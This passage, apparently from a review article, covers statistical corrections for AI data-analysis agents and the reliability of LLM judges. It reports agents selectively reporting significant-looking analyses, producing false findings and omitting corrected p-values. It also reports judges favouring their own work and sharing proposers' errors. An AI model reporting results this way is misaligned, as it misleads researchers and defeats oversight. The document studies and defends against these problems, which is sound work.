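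In simulations with no real differences, Nishino and colleagues' selective test had false positive rates close to the intended 5%, while an ordinary test gave too many false positives. Bonferroni correction also controlled false positives, but it had very little power to detect real differences because it had to allow for every path the search could have taken. With $M$ possible settings and 50 steps, there are $M^{50}$ paths, and each can end in a different comparison. On four real datasets, the selective test found a difference in 40% to nearly 100% of runs, and Bonferroni in at most 6%.

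The exact theory requires a finite set of possible settings, normally distributed noise of known size, and a search rule of this form. Nobody can write down such a rule for a language model, because the model may respond to anything in the files it reads.

### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues get round this by measuring the agent's selection instead of describing it. In their simulated trial of an ineffective employment programme, the rate of false findings was 98% for GPT-6-Luna, 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol, 74% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 54% for Claude Opus 5.5. The correction asks how much more willing an agent is to report a particular analysis when the result looks good. It has four steps:

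1. Save the agent's chosen analysis as a program, and note its p-value on the full data, $p$.
2. Draw many random subsamples of the data and run the program on each. Put a subsample in the favourable group if its p-value is $p$ or lower, and in the unfavourable group otherwise.
3. Give each subsample to a fresh copy of the agent, with the original prompt, and record whether it chooses the same analysis again.
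4. Calculate the share of replays that chose it in the favourable group, $a_1$, and in the unfavourable group, $a_0$.

The corrected p-value is then

$$p_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{p\,a_1}{p\,a_1+(1-p)\,a_0}$$

Suppose an agent reports $p=0.01$, and it chooses the same analysis when replayed on 10% of favourable subsamples and 0.5% of unfavourable ones. Of 10,000 datasets in which the null hypothesis is true, about 100 have a p-value of 0.01 or lower, and the agent would report the analysis in 10 of those. It would also report it in about 50 of the other 9,900. So of the roughly 60 datasets in which the agent reports this analysis, 10 have a p-value of 0.01 or lower. The corrected p-value is that fraction, $0.001/0.00595$, or about 0.17.

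The reported p-value has to be multiplied by 17. If the agent were equally likely to choose the analysis in both groups, the multiplier would be 1. If it never chose the analysis on unfavourable subsamples, the corrected p-value would be 1. Even under mild selection, where the agent reports an analysis with probability $1-p$ and another analysis otherwise, a 5% error rate becomes 9.75%.

The correction requires knowing only whether each replay ended with the same analysis, not which analyses the agent considered or might have considered.

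In some experiments, running an agent took up to 157,000 times as long as running a saved program. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore use the saved program to sort the subsamples into two groups first, and replay the agent only on the subsamples they need. They then use a small pilot to decide how to divide the replays between the groups, which cut the number required by a factor of three to five.

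The subsamples have to look like real datasets. The bootstrap, a common way of imitating new data, draws rows with replacement, which creates duplicates that an agent might notice. Gunsilius and colleagues instead draw without replacement. They also had to change the sample sizes in the documentation, because agents in early experiments spent time trying to explain why the documented sizes didn't match the data.

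### False positives and lost power

To test the correction, Gunsilius and colleagues used GPT-6-Luna on simulated trials with 2,000 participants and on data from three published experiments. They shuffled the treatment at random in two of the experiments and invented a treatment in the third, so there was no real effect to find. Each subsample contained a tenth of the data. To allow for the limited number of replays, they counted a result as significant only if a 95% upper limit for the corrected p-value was below 0.05.

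| Data | Replays per result | Significant as reported | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no effect | 240 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Simulated, no effect | 640 | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| Real experiments, no effect | 240 | 97.1% | 5.9% |
| Simulated, employment up 6.2 points | 240 | 100% | 49.5% |
| Simulated, employment up 9.6 points | 240 | 100% | 87.9% |

The false positive rates of 5.1% and 5.9% correspond to 5 of 99 datasets and 6 of 102, so the true rates could be anywhere from about 2% to 12%. The low rates are also partly automatic, because a result that can't be corrected counts as not significant, and in 19 of the 99 simulated datasets no replay chose the original analysis again. Gunsilius and colleagues also tested the method on a simple rule that picks the smallest of six p-values 80% of the time and a random one otherwise, for which they could calculate the exact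 correction. With 100 replays in each group, the method gave the same conclusion as the exact correction in 98% of datasets.

The correction reduces power, as the last two rows show. A test planned in advance would have detected the smaller effect 78.8% of the time and the larger one 99.0% of the time. Running the agents' saved programs on new datasets of the same size would have detected them 67.9% and 98.0% of the time, so fresh data remain better when they are available. Some of the loss occurs because the agent sometimes reported an outcome that the programme didn't affect. When it chose an outcome with a real effect, the corrected test detected the smaller effect 56.3% of the time.

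Hundreds of replays are necessary because strongly selective agents rarely repeat an analysis that doesn't look good. In the example above, the 0.5% rate comes from a single match in 200 replays. Two matches would lower the corrected p-value from 0.17 to 0.09, and zero matches would raise it to 1. Miao and colleagues paid $1.68 per agent run. At that price, 640 replays would cost about $1,100, far more than the original analysis.

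### What the replays take for granted

**The correction assumes that the agent reports faithfully.** In each replay, the agent describes its own analysis, then sees a description of the original and judges whether the two are the same. Gunsilius and colleagues call this assumption "trust your agent". If the agent wrongly declares a match in 1% of replays in both groups, the corrected p-value in the example falls from 0.17 to about 0.07. This is another case of shared error, because the same model chooses the analyses and compares them, and further replays would repeat its mistakes. For weaker agents, Gunsilius and colleagues recommend having a stronger model check the matches.

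This correction requires the agent to choose the same analysis often enough for it to recur in replays. A request to "find me something interesting" could lead to a different analysis every time, leaving no repeats to count. Narrower prompts make the correction more practical.

Replaying the agent's selection on small subsamples assumes that it selects the same way there as it did on the full dataset. Suppose the programme raises earnings by an amount that stands out among 2,000 participants but not among 200. On the full data, the agent would report employment only if it looked even better than earnings. On the subsamples, it would report employment more readily, so the replays would underestimate how selective the original choice was, no matter how many were run.

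The subsamples still need to be small. Because the agent chose this analysis on the full dataset, that dataset probably contains whatever made the analysis attractive, and large subsamples would contain it too. Gunsilius and colleagues prove that this distortion vanishes as the subsamples become a smaller share of the data. But for subsamples of a tenth of the data and an analysis that the agent chooses 10% of the time, the proof guarantees only that selection rates are off by no more than 34 percentage points. The case for the method at realistic subsample sizes therefore depends on the simulations.

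**The analysis must be sound.** Its p-value must be valid when the analysis is planned in advance. The correction does not fix coding errors or a badly designed comparison. The rows, or groups of rows such as countries, must also be independent, which excludes time series and spatial data.

**Nobody adjusted the prompt.** Replaying the final prompt cannot detect selection by a researcher who reworded it after seeing results.

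### Two published studies, reanalysed

In 1994, the economists David Card and Alan Krueger studied how fast-food employment changed after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05. Gunsilius and colleagues gave Card and Krueger's data on 410 restaurants to four agents and asked for the "most statistically compelling finding" they could justify. One agent, GPT-6-Luna, reported that the increase had added about three employees per restaurant. The table shows each agent's result after roughly 3,000 replays.

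| Agent | Reported p-value | Chosen again, favourable | Chosen again, unfavourable | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.025 | 12.6% | 7.2% | 0.043 |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 0.028 | 23.4% | 12.7% | 0.051 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.027 | 18.1% | 8.9% | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.041 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 0.041 |

The three GPT models were nearly twice as likely to choose their analysis when it looked good, which was enough to make their results borderline. In its replays, GPT-6-Luna favoured whichever measure of employment gave the most significant result, and the p-values clustered just below 0.05. Yet a stronger model judged 98.5% of these analyses methodologically sound.

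Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis about 90% of the time regardless of the result, and in 97% of its replays it declined to lead with the most compelling finding. It named the original study in 19% of the replays, but it behaved the same way when the researchers disguised the data. However, an agent's behaviour in one task is a poor guide to its behaviour in another, and the same model reported a false finding in 74% of the simulated trials.

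In the second study, Gunsilius and colleagues repeated Miao and colleagues' experiment on immigration and support for the welfare state, in which agents had reached conclusions that matched their assigned beliefs. With the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 agents with anti-immigration beliefs found a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 with pro-immigration beliefs found a significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent found a significant effect in the direction of its belief.

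Newer agents can still select results for their significance without favouring either side. When a fictional pro-immigration group asked for the most compelling finding, GPT-6-Luna tested six survey questions and reported that people in countries with more immigrants were less supportive of helping the unemployed. It chose this question for having "the clearest negative estimate", the opposite of what the group would have wanted. The replays chose the analysis again on 15.8% of favourable subsamples and 6.4% of unfavourable ones, which raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030. The upper limit was also below 0.05, so the finding remained significant after the correction.

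Miao and colleagues had proposed a different check, the m-value, which measures how extreme a result is among the results of all the analyses that agents with various assigned beliefs try on the same data. For this finding it was 0.23, which is not extreme. An m-value can show that an agent chose an unusual analysis, but it depends on which beliefs the researcher assigns, and it doesn't measure the evidence against the null hypothesis.

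The corrected p-values in both reanalyses are less certain than those in the simulations. Each subsample contained more than a third of the restaurants or countries, compared with a tenth of the data in the simulations, so it probably retained more of the patterns that led the agent to choose its analysis.

### Why agents' own corrections fail

Agents often make their own correction for having run many tests. In the simulated trials without effects, GPT-6.1-Sol and the two Claude models mentioned a correction for nearly all their significant findings, and GPT-6-Luna did so for 58%. The false findings remained because the agents never returned the corrected p-value as their result. The corrected value appeared in the opening of the written report for only 7 to 25% of significant findings, depending on the model.

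Using the corrected values wouldn't have solved the problem either. A Bonferroni correction needs a list of tests fixed in advance, but the agents count the tests they ran, and that number depends on what they saw along the way. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests. When it analysed subsamples of the same data, it counted from 6 to 194. Between 25 and 36% of those subsample runs also reported an analysis that was not among the original 26, so the original list left out results that the agent could easily have reported.

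The same list was also so long that correcting for it left the finding far from significant. GPT-6.1-Sol used the Holm correction, a refinement of Bonferroni that treats the smallest p-value the same way, and its p-value rose from 0.027 to 0.70. A more complete list would have raised it further. The replays reported 129 different analyses, and correcting for just 38 would raise a p-value of 0.027 to 1. The replay correction gave 0.053, because it accounts only for how strongly the choice of this one analysis depended on its result.

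Even a complete list of the tests an agent ran would provide only unconditional coverage. An analysis needs no correction if the agent would have reported it whatever the result, however many others it tried. But if the agent rarely reports an analysis, and almost only when it is significant, the multiplier needed can be larger than the number of tests on the list.

Self-correction can also make the verdict arbitrary. Gunsilius and colleagues looked at 49 simulated trials with a real effect in which GPT-6.1-Sol had reported exactly the same analysis. It corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and made no correction in the other nine. The agent judged 30 of the 49 effects significant. When the researchers compared each p-value with those from trials without an effect in which the agent had reported the same analysis, 39 were significant. The nine additional effects had p-values between 0.003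 and 0.02. Three of the uncorrected runs had p-values in the same range and counted as significant only because the agent had not corrected them.

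## Testing hypotheses one after another as they are proposed

The corrections above apply to a search that has already ended. An agent that keeps proposing hypotheses and running experiments has no natural end point, so someone has to decide after each result whether to continue. Ordinary p-values don't account for these repeated decisions. If the null hypothesis is true and a researcher recomputes the p-value at ten evenly spaced points as data come in, the chance that at least one falls below 0.05 is about 19%. With unlimited checks, that chance approaches 100% for most common tests. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, describe an alternative measure of evidence that a researcher can check as often as they like.

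### E-values as bets

An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from data, whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payoff of a £1 bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, no such bet makes money on average, so a large payoff is evidence against the null hypothesis.

E-values from successive experiments are multiplied together, like the payoffs of a gambler who reinvests everything after each bet. Suppose an agent's first three experiments give e-values of 3, 2 and 4. The running product is 3, then 6, then 24. If the threshold is 20, the agent can stop after the third experiment and reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

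The threshold comes from Ville's inequality: if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the product ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. For example, suppose a gambler starts with £1 and stops on reaching £20. Since no bet is favourable, the gambler's expected final wealth is at most £1, whatever the stopping rule. If the gambler reached £20 more than 5% of the time, expected wealth would exceed $0.05 \times 20 = 1$, so the probability of reaching £20 is at most 5%. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) points out that, by the same argument, the chance of ever doubling your money in a series of fair bets is at most one half.

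The agent may use all its earlier results to choose the next experiment, as long as it chooses before seeing the new data. It may also continue after a weak result, or hand over to another team that multiplies its own e-values into the product.

### Turning p-values into e-values

Most statistical tests produce p-values, which a simple formula converts:

$$e=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

When the null hypothesis is true, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average of $1/(2\sqrt{p})$ over that range is 1, so $1/(2\sqrt{p})$ is a valid e-value. The e-values 3, 2 and 4 correspond to p-values of 0.028, 0.063 and 0.016.

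| p-value | e-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.0006 | 20 |

Converting p-values to e-values loses a lot of evidence. A single experiment needs a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach an e-value of 20. The three experiments' combined e-value of 24 corresponds to an overall p-value of 1/24, or 0.042, while Fisher's method, a standard way of combining independent p-values, would give 0.0018. But Fisher's method is valid only if the analyst fixed the number of experiments in advance. The threshold from Ville's inequality can also be stricter than necessary. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) gives the example of a 5% test that falsely rejects only 3.2% of the time, and shows that analysts who commit to a maximum number of rounds can use a lower threshold.

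The product has to include every e-value, even those below 1. If an agent could leave those out, each round would multiply the product by 1.25 on average even when the null hypothesis is true. After ten rounds, the expected product would be about 9 instead of 1.

### POPPER

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system on this principle. They named it POPPER, after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should test theories by trying to refute them. It takes a hypothesis in ordinary language, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2" (a signalling protein of the immune system), and tries to refute the corresponding null hypothesis:

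1. A design agent proposes a measurable sub-hypothesis, for instance that ZAP70 is more active in tissues where interleukin-2 genes are more active. It sees the names of the available tables and columns and the results of earlier tests, but not the data.
2. Another language model, the relevance checker, rates how strongly the main null hypothesis implies the null hypothesis of the proposed test. POPPER discards proposals with low ratings.
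3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis code and returns a p-value.
4. POPPER converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies it into the running product.
5. If the product reaches $1/\alpha$, POPPER accepts the hypothesis. Otherwise the design agent proposes another test, until the budget runs out.

Huang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10%, so the threshold was 10. For ZAP70, the first test had a p-value of 1, which cut the product to 0.5. The second had a p-value of 0.0088, which raised it to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, and the published totals imply that POPPER counted it as another factor of 0.5. The fourth had a p-value of 0.00047, which raised the product to 30.8.

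Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on two benchmarks. DiscoveryBench has 86 hypotheses from published research in sociology, biology, the humanities, economics, engineering and meta-science. TargetVal has hypotheses about whether particular genes regulate interleukin-2 or interferon-gamma, which are tested using 22 tables with about 85 million records. The researchers shuffled the columns of the data to create hypotheses that were certainly false. POPPER could run up to three tests per hypothesis on DiscoveryBench and five on TargetVal.

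| Method | Measure | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | False positives | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| POPPER | Power | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |
| Without relevance checker | False positives | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| With Fisher's method | False positives | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

These results are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, false positives on interleukin-2 rose to 78%.

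POPPER's false positive rates are close to the 10% target only because its test is so conservative. If every p-value had been valid, the product of the e-values would have reached 10 in about 1% of cases with three tests and 2% with five. POPPER therefore accepted false hypotheses roughly five to ten times as often as it would have if its assumptions held.

Huang and colleagues also gave the interleukin-2 task to nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians who had or were pursuing PhDs. POPPER was 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. Its false positive rate and power did not differ significantly from theirs, though nine people are too few to rule out a considerable difference.

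### Assumptions an AI proposer is likely to break

POPPER's guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every test is true as well.
- The agents' training did not depend on the data, and each e-value has an expected value of at most 1 given everything the agents have already seen.
- The decision to stop depends only on results so far.

A simple program can enforce the stopping rule. The assumption about relevance is much easier to violate, because a language model can propose a test that is related to a hypothesis without following from it. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) cites one of POPPER's false positives, in which an agent may take a link between genetic variants and a gene's activity in one type of white blood cell as evidence of regulation that doesn't exist. More data would only make such an error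 more convincing. The relevance checker helps a great deal, but it is also a language model. It rated 85% of a sample of 90 proposals as strongly implied, while human raters passed 77%.

An agent can also break the assumption that each e-value is valid given the past, especially if it works with a fixed database. Suppose it runs nearly the same test twice on the same rows and gets a p-value of 0.01 each time. Each p-value converts to an e-value of 5, so the product is $5 \times 5 = 25$, although the second test added almost no evidence. The execution agent also looks at the data before choosing a statistical method, so it can search for a good result within a single round.

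It is also doubtful that these databases are independent of the model's training data, because many of them are public. Huang and colleagues can't detect this problem from their false positive rates, because they measured those rates on shuffled data.

### Accepting an agent's changes to itself

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) treats the decision to keep or reject a rewritten instruction as a betting game. It runs the current instruction and the rewritten candidate on the same questions, and ignores questions that both get right or both get wrong. It keeps a running product that starts at 1, multiplying it by 1.5 when only the candidate is right and by 0.5 when only the current instruction is right. A candidate that is no better wins at most half of these disagreements on average, so the expected multiplier is at most 1. PACE accepts the candidate if the product reaches 20, and rejects it if the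 questions run out first.

Acceptance takes at least eight disagreements, because $1.5^7$ is only 17.1, which is below the required 20. If two instructions disagree on 6% of questions, eight disagreements take about 130 questions, so PACE would accept almost nothing in a loop like Hu and Tang's, which has 16 selection items. The bets are also too large for modest improvements. If a candidate wins 60% of disagreements, it is better, but its product tends to shrink by about 3% per disagreement. With multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8, the product would tend to grow, but reaching 20 would take about 150 disagreements.

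ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models, using the same 40 questions in every round and 120 separate questions to check the results. In one experiment, the starting instruction contained a harmful sentence, and removing it raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 57 points. A greedy loop, which kept every change that raised the score, accepted 3.4 changes per run, and 42% of them brought no improvement on the separate questions. PACE accepted only the real improvement in all five runs. A paired test with a fixed number of questions did the same, which suggests that most of the benefit came from demanding strong evidence, not from testing sequentially. When ZayxShawn reduced the available improvement to 18 points, the greedy loop gained all 18 and PACE gained 14.

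In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied randomly. The greedy loop still made 13 to 21 changes per run, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE made at most 0.3 changes per run.

PACE's 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so a run that tests 100 useless candidates could accept five of them on average. The proof also requires each disagreement to be a fair bet when the candidate is no better, which may no longer be true once earlier results on the same 40 questions have influenced the current instruction or the next proposal. ZayxShawn's evidence that PACE tolerates such reuse comes from experiments.

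When PACE accepts a candidate after eight straight wins, the candidate's observed win rate in disagreements is 100%, whatever its true win rate. Estimating the real gain therefore still requires new questions.

### Stopping a failing run early

Some judges score an agent's work after every step. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses these scores to stop runs that are likely to fail. Its null hypothesis is that the run will succeed, so a false positive means stopping a run that would have succeeded.

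After each step, E-valuator estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. If this ratio were exact, it would be a valid running product with a threshold of $1/\alpha$. But E-valuator has to learn the ratio from a few hundred runs with known outcomes, and errors in the estimate can break the guarantee. It therefore takes a separate set of successful runs, records the highest ratio each one reached, and picks a threshold that few successful runs should exceed. With the study's settings, a 5% limit on false alarms requires at least 116 successful runs to set the threshold.

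Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematics and general knowledge questions. The table shows the results on one of them, HotpotQA, with a 40% limit on false alarms.

| Stopping rule | Good runs stopped | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from a version of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
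| Judge's raw scores, threshold set from data | 12% | 36% |

On a set of mathematics problems, stopping early with E-valuator reduced token use to 84% of the original, but overall accuracy fell from 57% to 49%.

The guarantee limits false alarms on good runs, but a run that E-valuator lets through may still be a failure. In the HotpotQA example, E-valuator missed 22% of failing runs. A user who cares more about false acceptances can swap the two hypotheses and limit those instead. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the agent, its scores separate good runs from bad ones less well, so E-valuator catches fewer failures. The limit on false alarms still holds, because the threshold comes from runs whose outcomes are known.

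### Thresholds for many hypotheses

For one null hypothesis, a threshold of 20 keeps the chance of a false rejection at or below 5%. If an agent tests $K$ hypotheses and reports the one with the largest e-value, the threshold has to be $K$ times as high. When all the null hypotheses are true, the average of the $K$ e-values is also an e-value, so it reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. The largest e-value can't be more than $K$ times the average, so it reaches $20K$ at most 5% of the time. This holds however closely related the hypotheses are.

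For sixteen hypotheses, the threshold is 320. Reaching it with one converted p-value would take $p = 0.0000024$, compared with 0.003 under the Bonferroni correction. The higher threshold is less of a burden over a series of experiments. If experiments on a true hypothesis typically double the product, reaching a threshold sixteen times as high takes only four more experiments.

An agent that does not know how many hypotheses it will test can raise the threshold with each one. For example, it can use a threshold of $20j(j+1)$ for the $j$-th hypothesis, which gives 40 for the first, 120 for the second and 2,200 for the tenth. The error probabilities then add up to at most 5% even if the agent never stops testing, but later hypotheses need far more evidence than early ones.

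A system that reports many findings may instead aim to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of its findings that are false. For $K$ hypotheses and a limit of $\alpha$, the e-BH procedure ranks the e-values and reports the top $k$, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$-th e-value is at least $K/(\alpha k)$. With sixteen hypotheses and a 10% limit, a single finding needs an e-value of at least 160, but four findings need only 40 each.

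Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, studied AI systems that look for patterns in the behaviour of other models, such as a tendency to draw orange cats when asked for cats in kitchens. Without statistical safeguards, the false discovery rate was between 40% and 95%, depending on the method. Reserving half of the queries to test the proposed patterns on fresh outputs, and applying e-BH to the results, brought the rate down to around the 10% target, but the systems found 36% fewer true patterns.

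Standard e-BH requires setting a maximum number of hypotheses in advance. An agent that allows for 100 but tests only 20 faces thresholds five times as high as necessary. Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, uses the actual number. In exchange, the proposer sees only the broad range that each e-value falls into when choosing what to test next, much like the one-bit feedback in Bertran and colleagues' experiments. DISCO also stops testing a hypothesis once its e-value is high enough or it has used up its rounds. It found more true patterns than the other methods with the same guarantee.

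### When to use a sequential test

If the data already exist and the search has produced one final hypothesis, a single test on a held-out set is usually better. That test requires a p-value of at most 0.05, while a p-value that is converted to an e-value would have to be at most 0.0006.

A sequential test is more useful when an agent can keep collecting new data, each observation is expensive, and nobody knows how large the effect is. Ramdas and Wang illustrate this with a test of whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time, with a 5% chance of each type of error. A test with a fixed sample size needs 280 flips. The sequential version keeps a running product, multiplying it by 1.2 after each head and by 0.8 after each tail. It rejects fairness if the product reaches 20 and stops without rejecting it if the product falls to 0.05.

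| True chance of heads | Average flips, sequential test | Flips, fixed test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 138 | 280 |
| 55% | 235 | 280 |
| 60% | 139 | 280 |
| 65% | 76 | 280 |

The two tests detect a biased coin about equally often. The sequential test is this efficient because its bets are designed for the question. Converting p-values, as POPPER does, works for almost any experiment but loses much of this efficiency.

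A developer can also combine the two approaches. With 1,000 held-out questions, they could release the questions in small batches, using each batch only once so that the guarantee holds, and stop testing a candidate as soon as the evidence is clear. This leaves the remaining questions for later candidates.

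## Checking whether the judge is independent of the proposer

Held-out data, corrected intervals and sequential tests protect against results that look good by chance, but not against errors the judge shares with the proposer. Anyone relying on a judge's approval therefore needs to know whether the judge tends to be wrong about the same candidates as the proposer.

### What independence requires

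A judge can reject a right candidate or accept a wrong one. Accepting wrong candidates is what inflates confidence, so the definition of independence concerns those. A judge is independent of the proposer if, among wrong candidates, its acceptance does not depend on who proposed them or why they were proposed:

$$P(\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong},\ \text{proposer},\ \text{reason})=P(\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong})$$

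An independent judge can still accept many wrong candidates, as long as it is equally likely to accept them from every proposer.

The false rule of algebra in the earlier example breaks this condition. A judge that has learned the same rule will accept a derivation that depends on it, but may well catch an arithmetic slip. Its false acceptance rate is therefore higher for a proposer with the same false rule than for one that only makes arithmetic slips.

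The reason for a proposal matters most when the proposer has seen the judge's verdicts. An agent that rewrites its answers to resemble ones the judge accepted will produce mistakes that this judge is unusually bad at catching. Repeated attempts also make the judge more likely to accept a wrong answer, even if the agent learns nothing from the verdicts. If a judge accepts 10% of wrong answers and its verdicts are independent of each other, an agent that submits ten wrong answers has a $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%, chance of getting at least one accepted.

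The definition has to allow for difficulty, because some mistakes are harder for any judge to spot. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking difficult mathematics step by step, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own answers than in those of two other models. GPT-5 also caught a smaller share in Gemini's answers than in the other two sets, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to spot, and its result isn't clear evidence of leniency towards itself. A fair test therefore has to compare several judges on the same wrong answers.

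### Four kinds of independence

People use "independent" for several arrangements, each of which removes a different kind of error. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) distinguishes independence of context, timing, structure and model. The table includes timing under context, lists structure as "role", and adds independence of data.

| Kind | What it requires | What it removes | What it leaves |
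|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The judge scores the winner on items that influenced neither the proposals nor the choice | Luck in the winning score | Any mistake the judge repeats on new items |
| Context | The judge sees the candidate, but not the conversation that produced it or any earlier review | Mistakes the judge would adopt from the proposer's argument | Mistakes the judge would make unaided |
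| Role | The judge gains nothing by approving and does not know whose work it is | Deference, and special treatment of its own work | Mistakes made in good faith |
| Model | A different model does the judging, ideally one with different training | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Mistakes common to many models |

Hiding authorship is a simple part of keeping the judge independent of the proposer, since being told who produced something can change the score a model gives it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200, then score the sets on a seven-point scale. Sets averaged 4.9 when labelled as the judge's own and 4.5 when labelled as another language model's. The effect was the same for true and false labels.

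### What an accepted answer is worth

Suppose a proposer answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, and a judge accepts 95% of the right answers, or 760. If the judge also accepts 10% of the 200 wrong answers, or 20, then 97% of the answers it accepts are right. If it shares many of the proposer's mistakes and accepts 60% of the wrong answers, or 120, then 86% of the answers it accepts are right.

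| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and independent | 95% | 10% | 97% |
| Competent, but shares errors | 95% | 60% | 86% |
| Weak and independent | 70% | 50% | 85% |

The weak judge in the last row is no more likely to accept this proposer's mistakes than anyone else's, but its approval is slightly weaker evidence than approval from the judge that shares the proposer's errors. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often a judge accepts right answers than wrong ones. Before the verdict, the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. Acceptance multiplies those odds by 9.5 for the first judge, 1.6 for the second and 1.4 for the third.

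Someone who tests a judge on other models' mistakes may find that it accepts 10% of them and conclude that 97% of the answers it accepts are right. If the judge accepts 60% of this proposer's mistakes, wrong answers are about five times as common among the accepted ones as that person estimated.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines verifier gain as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the proposer's own accuracy. In the example, the gains are 17, 6 and 5 percentage points. The study measured this gain in 37 models on nine sets of problems and examined 12 of the models more closely. Judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. When the judge and proposer came from different model families, the gain fell as the similarity between their solutions rose. Some of this may reflect ability, since strong models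 may write similar solutions and also make mistakes that are harder to catch.

### Different models, similar mistakes

A judge that is a different model from the proposer is still not fully independent of it, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten answer options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

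Pairs of models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more wrong answers. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. Replacing a judge with a competitor's best model may therefore remove fewer shared mistakes than hoped.

Kim and colleagues also showed how shared mistakes distort evaluation. They took the most accurate model from each company and used its answers as the answer key for the other models. Suppose such a judge gets 80% of questions right, another model gets 60% right, and both are right on 55%. Both are then wrong on 15%. If the two models choose the same wrong answer in a third of those cases, the judge marks the other model right on $55\% + 5\% = 60\%$ of questions, which matches its true accuracy. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the figure rises to 64%.

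In the experiment, judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge cannot give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend using questions with known answers to calibrate each combination of judge and model.

A different design doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with two "decision models" on about 5,000 verdicts for which human judgments were available. Decision models return probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and write no reasoning. When one of them, Jev, was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Some of these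 errors may be differences in standards, because most of the judges marked work lower than the human raters did. But the language models would still have been almost useless as a check on Jev's most confident verdicts.

### How many judges a panel is worth

A common remedy is to ask several judges and trust their agreement. How much this adds depends on the correlation between their errors. Record a 1 each time a judge is wrong and a 0 each time it is right. If $n$ judges have equally variable errors and an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average error is $1+(n-1)\rho$ times what it would be if they were independent. The panel is therefore as informative as a smaller number of independent judges:

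$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.6 are equivalent to $5/3.4$, or about 1.5, independent judges. With the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to $1/0.6$, or about 1.7.

Running one model several times as the judge adds the least independent information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between copies of Qwen3 judges, which makes five copies equivalent to less than 1.1 independent judges. Using five copies instead of one raised the accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 model from 46.3% to 48.2%. Correlations between copies of MiniMax judges were lower, at 0.66 to 0.71.

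Using different prompts and model families helps more, but a panel is still worth fewer independent judges than it contains. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The panel was still more accurate than any single judge.

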